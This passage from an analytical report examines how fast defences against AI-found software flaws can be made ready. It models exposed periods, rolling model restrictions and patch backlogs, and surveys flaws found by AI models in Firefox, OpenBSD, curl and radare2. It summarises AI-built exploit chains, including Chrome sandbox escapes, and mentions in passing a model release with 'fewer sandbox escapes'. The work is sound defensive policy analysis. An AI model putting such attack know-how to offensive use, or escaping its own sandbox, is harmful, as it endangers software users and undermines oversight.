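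Claude also rated flaws as more severe than the maintainers did. Among the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Readiness may therefore require far fewer repairs than the raw totals imply, but it depends on repairing the right flaws, which someone must first identify.

### Releasing and installing the patch

A finished patch may wait for the project's next scheduled release, although maintainers can bring the release forward. The curl project moved a release a few weeks earlier, to 14 October, after receiving a report of one significant flaw (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). The same release fixed 21 lesser flaws.

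Every organisation that runs the software must then install the patch. A yearly study of data breaches by the telecommunications company Verizon tracks how organisations deal with flaws that attackers are already using, as catalogued by the American cybersecurity agency CISA. According to SecurityWeek (2026), the median time to fully patch such a flaw rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025. Organisations fully patched 26% of the flaws, down from 38%, while the typical organisation had 50% more of them to patch. These figures predate Mythos Preview, so installation was already slowing before the new supply of patches arrived.

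The security company Qualys supplied some of Verizon's data, covering more than a billion repair records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case. In 2025, 35% of these cases were still open four weeks after CISA had listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier. Organisations closed cases as fast as before, a median of nine days after detection, and closed more of them than in any previous year. But the number of cases had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years.

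Verizon suggested that the data may reveal a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process that relies on people to sort flaws, approve changes and wait for a permitted time to make them. Qualys concludes that organisations should let software install patches automatically, though it sells products for that purpose. The limit would apply only to current practice, and an organisation could patch faster by accepting more risk that an untested update breaks something.

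For some equipment, faster approval would make little difference. Qualys found that 9% of cases, about 47 million, had no prospect of repair in the near term. Organisations struggle to repair even edge devices, such as the firewalls and remote-access gateways that connect their networks to the internet. ASIS International (2025), citing the previous year's Verizon study, reports that organisations fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws in these devices during the year, despite working hard at it. Edge devices made up 22% of the targets when attackers exploited software flaws, up from 3%. Some older hospital and factory equipment no longer gets updates, so its owners have to isolate or replace it.

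Attackers can move faster than any of this. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Verizon found attackers now compromise systems within hours, down from months. That is what attackers can do, not an average over all flaws, but it is far below 43 days. Releasing a patch can start a race between attackers and the organisations installing it, because the patch shows attackers where to look, as in Epoch AI's Firefox experiments. If AI helps maintainers publish fixes faster but organisations install them no faster, slow organisations could become more exposed.

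The attack figures do not yet show this happening. Exploiting software flaws has become the most common way into a network and now starts 31% of breaches, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). But CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI. Discussing VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026 on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said that the number of published flaws had risen sharply but the number that attackers exploited was not growing year over year. Those data predate Z.ai's release of the GLM-5.3 weights in August, so they offer little evidence of what happens once anyone can download a model that builds exploits.

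### Biological defences

Defences against engineered pathogens also combine a quick technical step with slow work in the physical world. Vaccines are the best-documented case. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19, and the American company Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. It gave the first volunteer a dose in March. Trials and regulatory review then took most of the year, and in December Britain became the first country to authorise an mRNA vaccine. By November 2021, about half the world's population had received a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine.

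The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, and the work built on years of research into related viruses. A better design tool could have saved only a few days. AI might help more by choosing candidates that are less likely to fail in trials, but researchers must still wait to see whether vaccinated people fall ill less often, and factories must make billions of doses. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a pathogen. Even if it succeeds, a contagious disease could spread widely before most people were vaccinated.

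A good respirator filters a new virus as well as an old one, so a government can buy protective equipment before any threat appears. Factories may need months to fill a large order, and a lack of funding often delays the order far longer. During the influenza pandemic of 2009, the United States distributed about 85 million respirators from its national stockpile. It had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived more than ten years later. Respirators also deteriorate in storage, so a government has to keep buying replacements to remain ready.

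Screening DNA orders looks more like a software problem. A company that makes DNA compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. It can update its screening software quickly, and AI may help it recognise disguised sequences. Getting every supplier to screen is slower. The American government issued guidance to suppliers in 2010 and revised it in 2023, but both versions were voluntary. An attacker needs only one company that does not check, so how soon this defence is ready depends on the pace of legislation and international agreement.

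### Where AI saves time

If AI made finding software flaws almost instant, fixing one would still take about eight weeks, with two weeks to write a patch and 43 days to install it. This estimate is rough because the two figures describe different sets of flaws, and the sum leaves out checking and the wait for a release. Still, a well-staffed project whose users update at the typical speed could repair a single flaw well within the four to seven months that AISI measured.

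Most of the delay comes from queues, and AI shortens a queue only at the steps it can take over. It could take over more of the checking and patch-writing, as Apache's reviewed patches suggest, but the curl reports show that maintainers cannot yet rely on it to judge which flaws matter. Until then, more money would pay for people to do that judging. Installation is harder to speed up, because a hospital or power company must first test that an update will not stop a vital system. AI could help run those tests, but the operator still has to choose when to interrupt the service, and still takes the blame if something fails.

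AI cannot make a discontinued device accept a patch, but the device's owner can limit what an intruder could do with it. Anthropic recommends such measures because they do not depend on any single patch arriving in time. They include safer default settings, logins that require more than a password, and records detailed enough to reveal an intrusion. Like a stockpile of respirators, they offer some protection against threats nobody has identified yet, and an organisation can put them in place before the next model appears.

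## When defences catch up: a simple model

Four quantities, each counted in months, determine whether defenders finish in time:

- *R* is defenders' readiness time for a new capability.
- *L* is the diffusion lag for that capability.
- *F* is advance preparation, the part of the work that defenders finish before the capability appears because somebody saw it coming.
- *G* is the interval between one generation of frontier models and the next.

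Suppose a new capability appears at month zero. Defenders finish at month *R* − *F*, and attackers get the capability from an open-weight model at month *L*. If attackers get it first, society is exposed until defenders finish. The exposed period, *E*, is therefore:

*E* = max(0, *R* − *F* − *L*)

The zero covers cases in which defenders finish early. The numbers in these examples are illustrative, although a five-month lag is within the range that AISI measured for hacking skill. If readiness takes nine months, the lag is five months and nobody prepares in advance, the exposed period is four months. Two months of advance preparation would reduce it to two. If defenders needed only four months, then even without advance preparation they would finish a month before attackers got the capability, so there would be no exposed period.

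The formula includes both of Toner's ways of lengthening the adaptation buffer. Limited restrictions raise *L*, and better forecasts can raise *F*. Adding a month to either has the same effect, but a month's warning seldom saves a month of work. Before a capability appears, a hospital can list its equipment and separate its networks, but it cannot patch flaws that nobody has found. If two months' warning saves two weeks of work, *F* is half a month.

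The formula gives the length of the exposed period but not its severity. With *R* = 9 and *L* = 5, defenders are ready at month nine for what the frontier could do at month zero. By then, attackers can get what the frontier could do at month four. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, attackers can handle tasks 2^(4/4.7), or about 1.8, times as long as the tasks defenders prepared for. With a doubling time of eight months, the same four-month gap gives a ratio of 1.4. Faster progress at the frontier therefore makes a given delay more dangerous.

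*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) uses a formula of the same shape for a single software flaw, subtracting the time attackers need to build a reliable exploit from the time defenders need to repair the flaw. If repair takes 60 days and an exploit takes 40, attackers can use the flaw for 20 days. If AI lets them build exploits four times as fast, they need only 10 days and can use the flaw for 50. Even an instant exploit would add only 10 more days, so from then on the time attackers have depends almost entirely on how fast defenders repair the flaw.

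### Three regimes

Readiness time may change from one generation of models to the next. The table shows the exposed period for five generations released six months apart, with a lag of five months and no advance preparation. It covers three cases, in which readiness time starts at nine months and then falls by a month per generation, stays the same, or rises by a month per generation.

| Generation | Exposed months if *R* shrinks | Exposed months if *R* is constant | Exposed months if *R* grows |
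|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

If readiness time shrinks, defenders are late for the first four generations and on time from the fifth. If it stays constant, society is exposed for four months out of every six indefinitely. If it grows, the exposed periods eventually become continuous. The third generation's exposed period lasts six months, as long as the interval between generations, so the fourth's begins as soon as the third's ends. From month 17 onwards, attackers always have some capability that defences cannot yet withstand.

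Exposed periods run together whenever *E* is at least as long as *G*, so more frequent releases can cause permanent exposure even if readiness time stays the same. With an exposed period of four months and a new generation every three months, society is exposed from month five onwards. This may not happen if more frequent releases also mean smaller steps, because each step might then need less defensive work.

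Cyber defence could follow any of the three patterns. Readiness time would shrink if newer models took over more of the checking and repair, and it would grow if each model found more flaws than the last. It would stay roughly constant if most of the delay came from organisations testing and installing patches. In biodefence, readiness time would stay long for new vaccines but could be close to zero for stockpiled respirators.

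Reducing readiness time may not be enough, because the lag can shrink too. AISI's estimates of the lag for open-weight models fell between 2025 and 2026. If readiness time and the lag both fell by a month per generation, the exposed period would stay at four months.

Speeding up one part of the defensive work may not help much either. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws that defenders discover and patch while a growing number of attackers exploit them. In one version, the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attackers' growth rate is below both the rate of discovery and the effective rate of patching. In the paper's numerical example, AI speeds up both sides. Patching becomes faster, but discovery becomes the bottleneck and the expected number of exploits becomes unlimited. In open-source software in 2026, patching was the bottleneck instead, because AI models found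 flaws much faster than maintainers patched them.

### How a temporary wait becomes a rolling restriction

Suppose developers withhold each model until defences against it are ready. Preparing those defences takes nine months, nobody starts before the model is built, and developers build a new model every three months. They release the first model at month nine. By then they have built three more, at months three, six and nine, and are still withholding them. At month 12 they release the month-three model and build another, which they withhold. From month nine onwards, they are always withholding three models.

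This is a rolling restriction, although no model waits longer than defences require. The number of generations withheld is the wait divided by the interval between generations, or (*R* − *F*)/*G*. The newest released model is always between nine and twelve months old. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of tasks that frontier models can complete nearly quadruples in nine months. But with a lag of five months, attackers can use an open-weight equivalent for the last four months of every wait, so the restriction no longer keeps the capability from them during those months.

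If the wait fell to two months, developers would withhold nothing for one month in every three. They could stop restricting new models altogether only if *F* reached *R*, meaning defences were ready before each model appeared.

The example also assumes that defenders can prepare for three generations at once. Suppose instead that the same people prepare for one generation at a time, and each takes them nine months. They finish the first at month 9, the second at month 18 and the third at month 27. Those models appeared at months 0, 3 and 6, so they wait 9, 15 and 21 months. Every later model waits six months longer than the one before it. The strategy then moves towards indefinite restriction because there are too few defenders, even though nobody decided to make the restriction permanent.

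### Clearing a backlog

Software repair is like the case with one team, because flaws found by successive models join the same queue. Suppose the first model finds 6,000 flaws at once, maintainers fix 300 a month, and a new model arrives every six months. In one scenario, each model finds half as many new flaws as the last. In the other, every later model finds 3,000. The table shows the backlog just after each model's findings arrive.

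| Month | Backlog if findings halve | Backlog if each later model finds 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 6 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| 12 | 6,900 | 8,400 |
| 18 | 5,850 | 9,600 |
| 24 | 4,425 | 10,800 |
| 36 | about 1,100 | 13,200 |

If findings halve with each new model, the models eventually find about 12,000 flaws, and maintainers clear the backlog in about 40 months. If later models keep finding 3,000 each, an average of 500 flaws arrive each month and maintainers fix 300, so the backlog never clears. At month six, the backlog has grown by a fifth in both scenarios, so nobody could tell from its size which one they were in until the third model arrived, a year after the first.

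If maintainers doubled their capacity to 600 flaws a month, they would clear the second backlog for the first time at month 30. After that, each new batch would take five months to fix, leaving one month in six with no known flaws outstanding. A government that waited until no known flaws remained would therefore have only brief opportunities to relax restrictions, even with enough maintainers to keep up.

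In Faghani's model, defences catch up only if, in the long run, findings that need action arrive more slowly than defenders can deal with them. If programmers introduce no new flaws, the existing ones are eventually all found, and the surge caused by AI passes. If programmers keep introducing flaws, for example through new code or changed settings, the work never ends. Faghani also assumes that overloaded teams become worse at deciding what to fix first, so dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones and a backlog can do more harm than its size suggests.

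Faghani tested defences in a simulation of 260 connected systems, with invented values for quantities such as repair capacity. Doubling repair capacity while also weakening the connections between systems worked best. According to the paper's abstract, weaker connections can do more than faster repair in networks built around a few hubs. But in the paper's results for such a network, faster repair did more, so the simulation gives little guidance on which to fund first.

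Even a limited supply of flaws can take a long time to exhaust. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study attacks on AI systems, but their proof applies to any list of flaws that meets three conditions. Every open flaw must keep at least some fixed chance, *ε*, of discovery in each round of testing. Repairs must work, and later updates must not undo them. If there are *N* flaws, defenders then close all of them with probability at least 1 − *δ* within this many rounds:

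ln(*N*/*δ*)/*ε*

If there are 6,000 flaws and each has a 10% chance of being discovered each month, about half would be gone within seven months. Under the formula, it would take about 134 months, or eleven years, to be 99% sure that all of them were closed. A standard that tolerated some remaining flaws would allow release much earlier than one that required none.

Majumdar and Chavan show that if the list of flaws grows without limit, defenders can eventually close every particular flaw while some other flaw is always open. Similarly, a rolling restriction can eventually be lifted for every particular model while some other model is always restricted. The whole strategy therefore depends partly on whether software flaws do run out, which is an empirical question.

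### When both sides increase their efforts

Attackers also use AI to search for flaws. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find that, for zero-days, growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Suppose a system contains *N* flaws. Attackers put in effort *A* and defenders put in effort *D*, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until there are none left. The two sides search independently. The expected number of flaws that attackers find and defenders miss, *S*, is:

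*S* = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*))/*N*

The first factor is the number of flaws that attackers find, and the rest is the share of all flaws that defenders have missed. If a system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 100, they mostly find different ones, and attackers have about 90 zero-days. If each finds 500, attackers have 250. If each finds 900, the number falls back to 90, because defenders have found most of what attackers find. Once defenders find all 1,000, attackers have none, however hard they search.

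This supports restricting access first. If defenders with early access find 900 flaws while attackers can still find only 100, attackers have about 10 zero-days. When attackers later get the same tools, that number rises to 90. Society avoids the middle stage, in which both sides find 500 flaws and attackers have 250 zero-days.

The equation makes two assumptions that favour defenders. First, it assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defenders clearly win in the long run only if they find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear. Second, it treats a flaw as closed once defenders have found it. If defenders find 900 of the 1,000 flaws but repair only 90, attackers who find 900 have about 819 they can use, rather than the 90 they would have if defenders had repaired all 900. Better discovery tools could therefore leave society in the early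 stage, which favours attackers, for as long as repair lags behind.

Defenders might benefit sooner because automated tools may find more of the same flaws than people working separately would. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favours defence, because attackers then find fewer flaws that defenders have missed. But the overlap would be smaller if attackers used a newer model than defenders, or searched software that defenders had not scanned.

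Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce the shift from offence to defence. A full defence at any point must stop attacks there. Defenders must be able to cover every point if they invest enough. When they invest less, attackers must be able to find gaps. An attack must achieve something if it succeeds at even one gap, and fail if it succeeds at none.

When defenders cannot cover every point, equal growth on both sides can keep helping the attacker. In missile defence, if each interceptor stops its target 80% of the time, an average of two missiles get through when 10 interceptors face 10 missiles, and 20 get through when 100 face 100. This pattern continues unless the defender can fill the sky with interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Biological defence could have the same problem if designing a new pathogen remained much easier than protecting everyone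 against it. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have used a similar calculation for about a decade. A powerful enough quantum computer would break widely used forms of public-key encryption, which protect web traffic and software updates. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must replace these methods before anyone builds one, and sooner if their data must stay secret for a long time. Mosca (2017), in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, gives the test as an inequality. An organisation should worry if:

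*X* + *Y* > *Z*

Here *X* is the number of years data must stay secret, *Y* is the time it takes to move to new encryption, and *Z* is the time until somebody can break the old encryption. Suppose medical records must stay secret for 10 years, the move takes 8 years, and a suitable quantum computer arrives in 15 years. Records encrypted just before the move ends must stay secret until year 18, but an attacker who copied them could read them in year 15.

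Without *X*, the test becomes *Y* > *Z*, which matches the condition for an exposed period. The migration time, *Y*, corresponds to *R*, and the time until the threat arrives, *Z*, corresponds to *F* + *L* if defenders use all of *F* for work. Secrecy needs the extra term because attackers can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later. A software patch protects a machine from the day somebody installs it, although it does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

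Cryptographers have had far more warning than defenders had of Mythos Preview. No known quantum computer can break the old encryption, yet the American standards agency NIST published its first replacements in August 2024. The schedule is still tight. American federal agencies must protect their most sensitive systems in stages by the end of 2030 and 2031, and the rest by 2035. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* explains that this time includes building the new methods into products, buying those products and fitting them into existing systems.

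The threat may also arrive earlier than planned. In November 2026, Eugenia Lostri, a security policy analyst at Google, told congressional staff that the company thought the time left was shrinking, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*. Google has set a target of 2029. Defenders against AI misuse have the same problem, because a developer can shorten *L* by publishing a model earlier than expected.

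Mosca warned that a hurried migration would be expensive and disruptive and would lead to vulnerable implementations. Similarly, maintainers who cut *R* by releasing poorly tested patches may create more flaws to repair later.

Cryptographers designed the new methods to withstand quantum computers as a class, so if the mathematics holds, a larger machine should not require another migration. Defenders against AI may lack this advantage and have new work with every generation of models.

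### Skills that spread at different speeds

The formula uses one lag and one readiness time for each generation, as if hacking were a single skill. In mid-2026, though, open-weight models were closer to the frontier in attacking simulated networks than in building exploits. Suppose the lag is four months for network attacks and seven for exploits, and defenders need nine months to prepare for either. The exposed periods are then five months and two months. If an attack requires both skills, an attacker who depends entirely on the model can't start until month seven, while one who can already build exploits can start at month four. Using the average lag of five and a half months would give the wrong starting date for both attackers.

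The same difficulty arises in judging whether attackers or defenders are winning. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that "offense-defense balance" can refer to spending, the extent of damage or the difficulty of an attack, among other things. These may not change together. For example, defenders might make most attacks more expensive while the few that succeed cause greater losses. The paper therefore considers pushing the balance towards defence more useful than deciding which side it favours. That is reasonable advice for funding research, but a developer deciding whether to lift a restriction still needs to judge whether defences are good enough.

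Capabilities that appear abruptly, as Pilz and colleagues describe, also limit *F*, because defenders without a forecast can prepare only with measures that would help against many kinds of attack.

### The slowest defenders

An average readiness time can hide the organisations most at risk. If 50 of 100 hospitals need three months to prepare, 40 need nine and 10 need 39, the average is nine months. With a lag of five months, that average gives an exposed period of four months. But half the hospitals are ready in time, 40 are exposed for four months, and the other 10, which may be the ones attackers look for, are exposed for almost three years.

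*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises a concern about what it calls trailing-edge organisations. The prediction that rising investment will eventually favour defence depends on companies investing in defence. If attackers invest and a particular company does not, the attackers gain an advantage over that company whatever happens elsewhere. Society's readiness therefore depends partly on which organisations it could do without for a time.

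The number of attacks matters too. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who must get through several defences before anyone detects them. It finds that the chance of at least one breach is very sensitive to how fast defenders detect attackers compared with how fast attackers get through. In a simplified example where each of ten layers stops half the attackers who reach it, about one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If slower detection means each layer stops only 40%, about one in 165 succeeds, and defenders would need 14 layers to get back to the original level. When attackers can make thousands of attempts, a modest loss of speed can therefore turn breaches from rare events into regular ones.

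*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers* also points out that defenders can slow attackers down. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms. A bank can slow them further by requiring a person to approve risky transfers or by locking an account after repeated failures. These measures could shorten readiness time for organisations that cannot patch quickly, because they do not require anyone to find the particular flaw an attacker will use.

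### Who has access during the wait

The formula treats readiness time and the diffusion lag as independent, but a restriction can change both. Some defenders need the restricted model to find and repair their own flaws. A water utility that is refused access may have to wait for an open-weight equivalent, which attackers get at the same time. If it then needs nine months to find and repair its flaws and has made no other preparations, it is exposed for nine months, whether the lag was five months or two years. A longer lag delays this exposure, but shortens it only if the utility uses the time to prepare in other ways or receives patches from defenders who had access.

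Tighter access can therefore lengthen the exposed period. Suppose that under a restriction, readiness time (*R*) is nine months and the lag (*L*) is five, leaving society exposed for four months. Excluding more defenders might reduce leaks and raise the lag to seven months, but if readiness time also rose to 12, the exposed period would grow to five. Admitting more defenders might cut readiness time to six months and the lag to four, reducing the exposed period to two. A tighter restriction shortens exposure only if it adds more to the lag than to readiness time.

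Giving defenders wider access also has risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developing AI for defence may also speed up offence, sometimes unpredictably. It cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Pilz and colleagues also doubt that better models would be enough for defenders in biotechnology. If no defence would work against a particular pathogen, *R* has no finite value, and no achievable lag would be long enough for defenders to catch up.

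## Absolute thresholds of readiness

When every new model creates new defensive work, restrictions carry over from one model to the next. An absolute threshold could stop this by giving defenders a task they can finish. It might require software with no exploitable flaws, defences that hold however skilled the attacker is, or a fixed level of performance, such as installing patches within a certain number of days. Engineers have tried all three, and their experience is some indication of how long such standards last.

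### Whether software runs out of flaws

Waiting for software with no exploitable flaws makes sense only if flaws run out. Security researchers were debating this twenty years before Mythos Preview, usually in terms of whether flaws are sparse or dense. Each repair removes 2% of what an attacker could find in a program with 50 serious flaws, but repairing a few hundred makes almost no difference if the program has 50,000.

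Eric Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, used public records of software flaws to test whether repairs were using up a limited stock. If they were, people should find flaws in a given version of a program less often as it aged. He found little sign of this in the records for several operating systems. He therefore doubted that looking for flaws was worthwhile, since it hardly reduced the stock and each published flaw helped attackers against anyone who had not yet patched.

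Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, were more hopeful. They followed OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, through fifteen versions over seven and a half years, and worked out when each of 140 reported flaws had entered the code. About 62% were already in the code at the start of that period. People reported these old flaws at a falling rate, but the decline was slow, and the median old flaw lasted at least 2.6 years before anyone reported it.

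A third study, RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, 2017), examined more than 200 zero-day exploits that their owners had kept secret. On average, 6.9 years passed between the discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed undisclosed for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection. Such low overlap suggests that flaws are dense, because two groups searching a small stock would keep finding the same ones. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017) put the yearly rate of rediscovery at 15% to 20% for browsers, Android and an encryption library. The owners of RAND's exploits may have preferred flaws that others were likely to miss, which would explain part of the difference.

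All these studies infer the number of flaws from how often people find them, so their results depend on how people searched. A falling discovery rate could mean that few flaws are left, or only that the usual tools have found all they can.

OpenBSD is a later example. In 1998, the year Ozment and Schechter's study begins, its developers added a feature to their code for TCP, the protocol computers use to exchange data reliably. The feature lets a receiver report which stretches of data have arrived, so that the sender resends only the data in the gaps. OpenBSD kept a list of those gaps. It checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start. An attacker could give a start about two billion places away from the real data, and an arithmetic overflow would then make OpenBSD treat this number as both too low and too high. OpenBSD would delete the only gap on its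 list, try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crash.

Nobody reported the flaw for 27 years, until Carlini and colleagues found it by running Mythos Preview on OpenBSD a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total. The runs also produced several dozen less serious findings. OpenBSD's old code may have been slowly running out of flaws, as the evidence available in 2006 suggested, but only of flaws that people could find at the time.

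### Firefox from one model to the next

Having successive models search the same well-tested program is a better test of whether flaws are sparse. If they are, each stronger model should find fewer new flaws than the one before. Firefox has the longest public record of this kind. According to figures collected by the programmer Simon Willison, Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month in 2025. It fixed 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April.

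| Firefox version | Date | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | February 2026 | 22 | Flaws found with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 150 | April 2026 | 271 | Flaws found with Mythos Preview |
| 154 | August 2026 | 58 | Advisory entries, four of which each cover several bugs |
| 159 | October 2026 | 167 | Advisory entries, with a separate entry for each bug |

Mythos Preview found 271 flaws, twelve times as many as Opus 4.6 had, in code that the older model had already searched. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). But Mozilla Hacks' *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the team had also built a new search system in the meantime. It assigned one file to each of many virtual machines, had the model test suspected flaws there, and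 removed duplicate reports. This system had already found many unknown flaws with Opus 4.6, so some of the increase came from searching harder.

It is hard to tell whether the number has fallen since April, because Mozilla changed how it counts. Braun and Kerschbaumer explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026) that Mozilla used to group memory errors found by its own staff under one entry and now publishes an entry for each. They add that such counts are a poor measure of security, since companies need not publish flaws they find themselves. April's total of 423 also counted individual bugs, so it may be the fairest comparison. Firefox now has a new version every two weeks, and two versions with as many fixes as Firefox 159 would bring 334 fixes in a month.

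The change does not affect flaws that outsiders reported, which always had their own entries. Mozilla (2026) lists nearly 50 flaws reported by outsiders for Firefox 154, a release that followed about a month of work. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* gives a figure of 65 for Firefox 159, which followed two weeks of work. OpenAI reported 41 of those 65, all of high severity. More people may have been looking, but outsiders were still finding serious flaws six months after the Mythos Preview search.

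One entry in the August advisory covers bugs also present in a long-term edition based on Firefox 115, released in 2023. April's search had therefore either missed them or left them unrepaired. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 also used a previously unknown flaw, which Mozilla repaired only in Firefox 159. An attacker with a weaker model than Mythos Preview could still have exploited a flaw that months of scanning had not removed.

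### Other well-tested programs

Curl comes closest to showing that flaws can run out. The first Mythos Preview scan led to five reports. According to Garrity, three were false alarms, one was a bug that didn't affect security, and one was a real vulnerability. Of the 27 vulnerabilities from curl's October release and the November scan, only one was significant. People and machines keep finding flaws in curl, but hardly any would be much use to an attacker.

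The result was very different for radare2, a free program for analysing other software. Its maintainer had early access to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, and fixed every flaw Daybreak found. As pancake recounts in *Myths in R2Land* (2026), the project then signed up for Anthropic's scanner and received 372 reports two weeks later. The maintainer could reproduce every report and saw no false alarms. Anyone who had declared radare2 free of discoverable flaws after the first round would have been wrong within the year. The maintainer gives much of the credit to Anthropic's testing system rather than to the model alone.

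Newer models keep finding serious flaws in browsers and operating systems. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model built by linking flaws together. In the Chrome attack, loading a web page was enough to start another program on the user's computer. According to Kumari in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, Google assigned 62 identifiers to flaws the model found in Chrome, and 13 of those flaws allowed an escape from the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* notes that Anthropic published these results itself and that nobody has independently repeated the tests. Google's identifiers are evidence that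 the flaws were real, but not of how well the model exploited them.

### Mozilla's case for finishing the job

In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla nevertheless expects defenders to win. It argues that attackers used to have the advantage because automated tools missed some flaws that skilled people could find by reading the code. An attacker could pay someone to spend months looking for one such flaw, but a defender could not afford to have people search every file that way. If a model can do the same work, the defender can afford to search every file. Mozilla reports that Mythos Preview can find every category of flaw that people can.

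The argument also depends on future models not discovering something entirely new. Mozilla expects they won't, because programmers divide Firefox into modules so that people can understand it, and because an elite human researcher could have found every flaw discovered so far. It concludes that "the defects are finite". Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

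A fixed piece of code has a finite number of flaws, but it does not follow that anyone can tell when the last one is gone. A model that can find every category of flaw may still miss many flaws in each category, as the later Firefox reports suggest. Models have not found any flaw beyond human understanding, but this is weak evidence that none exist, because a model can reveal only the flaws it is able to find. Models are still getting better at finding flaws. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic claimed a further improvement in November.

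Defenders could try to estimate what remains by comparing two searches, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking some fish and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If one model finds *n*₁ flaws, another finds *n*₂, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is:

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If one model finds 300 flaws and the other finds 200, with 100 in common, the estimated total is 600. The two lists together contain 400, so about 200 remain undiscovered. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If both models find the easy ones and miss the hard ones, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. An attacker with a stronger model could exploit the flaws that the estimate leaves out.

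New code is the other difficulty. Changes to a program can also make its old code dangerous, as happened with FFmpeg, which many services use to process video. FFmpeg numbers the sections of each video frame and uses 65,535 to mean that a position belongs to no section. This has been a latent error since 2003, because a frame with enough sections would have a real section numbered 65,535. It became a security flaw only when programmers reorganised the code in 2010. Fuzzers and human reviewers then missed it until Mythos Preview found it. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit.

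Mozilla plans to have its AI system check every change before programmers add it to Firefox, according to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*. If that works, the only new flaws will be those the model cannot detect. But Mozilla warns that AI could write code too complicated for people to understand, and that flaws could then become harder to find as fast as models get better at finding them.

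A less demanding standard would tolerate some flaws as long as nobody can link them into a complete attack. An attacker who takes over the part of Firefox that displays a page must still escape the sandbox, so removing all the escapes would stop many attacks even if page-level flaws remained. This goal is more realistic for a browser, but it has the same weakness, because people can use only the models they have to judge whether a complete attack exists.

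### Defences that do not depend on the attacker's skill

When a defence depends on finding and fixing flaws, defenders compete with attackers to find them first. Some defences avoid this contest by making a whole kind of attack impossible. The simplest are physical. An intruder cannot use a network to delete a backup that is not connected to it, and a mechanical relief valve opens at its set pressure whatever a water plant's computers are doing. A more capable AI model would not change either fact. These guarantees are narrow, though. A backup does not stop an intruder from stealing data, and it is useless if the data was corrupted before it was copied.

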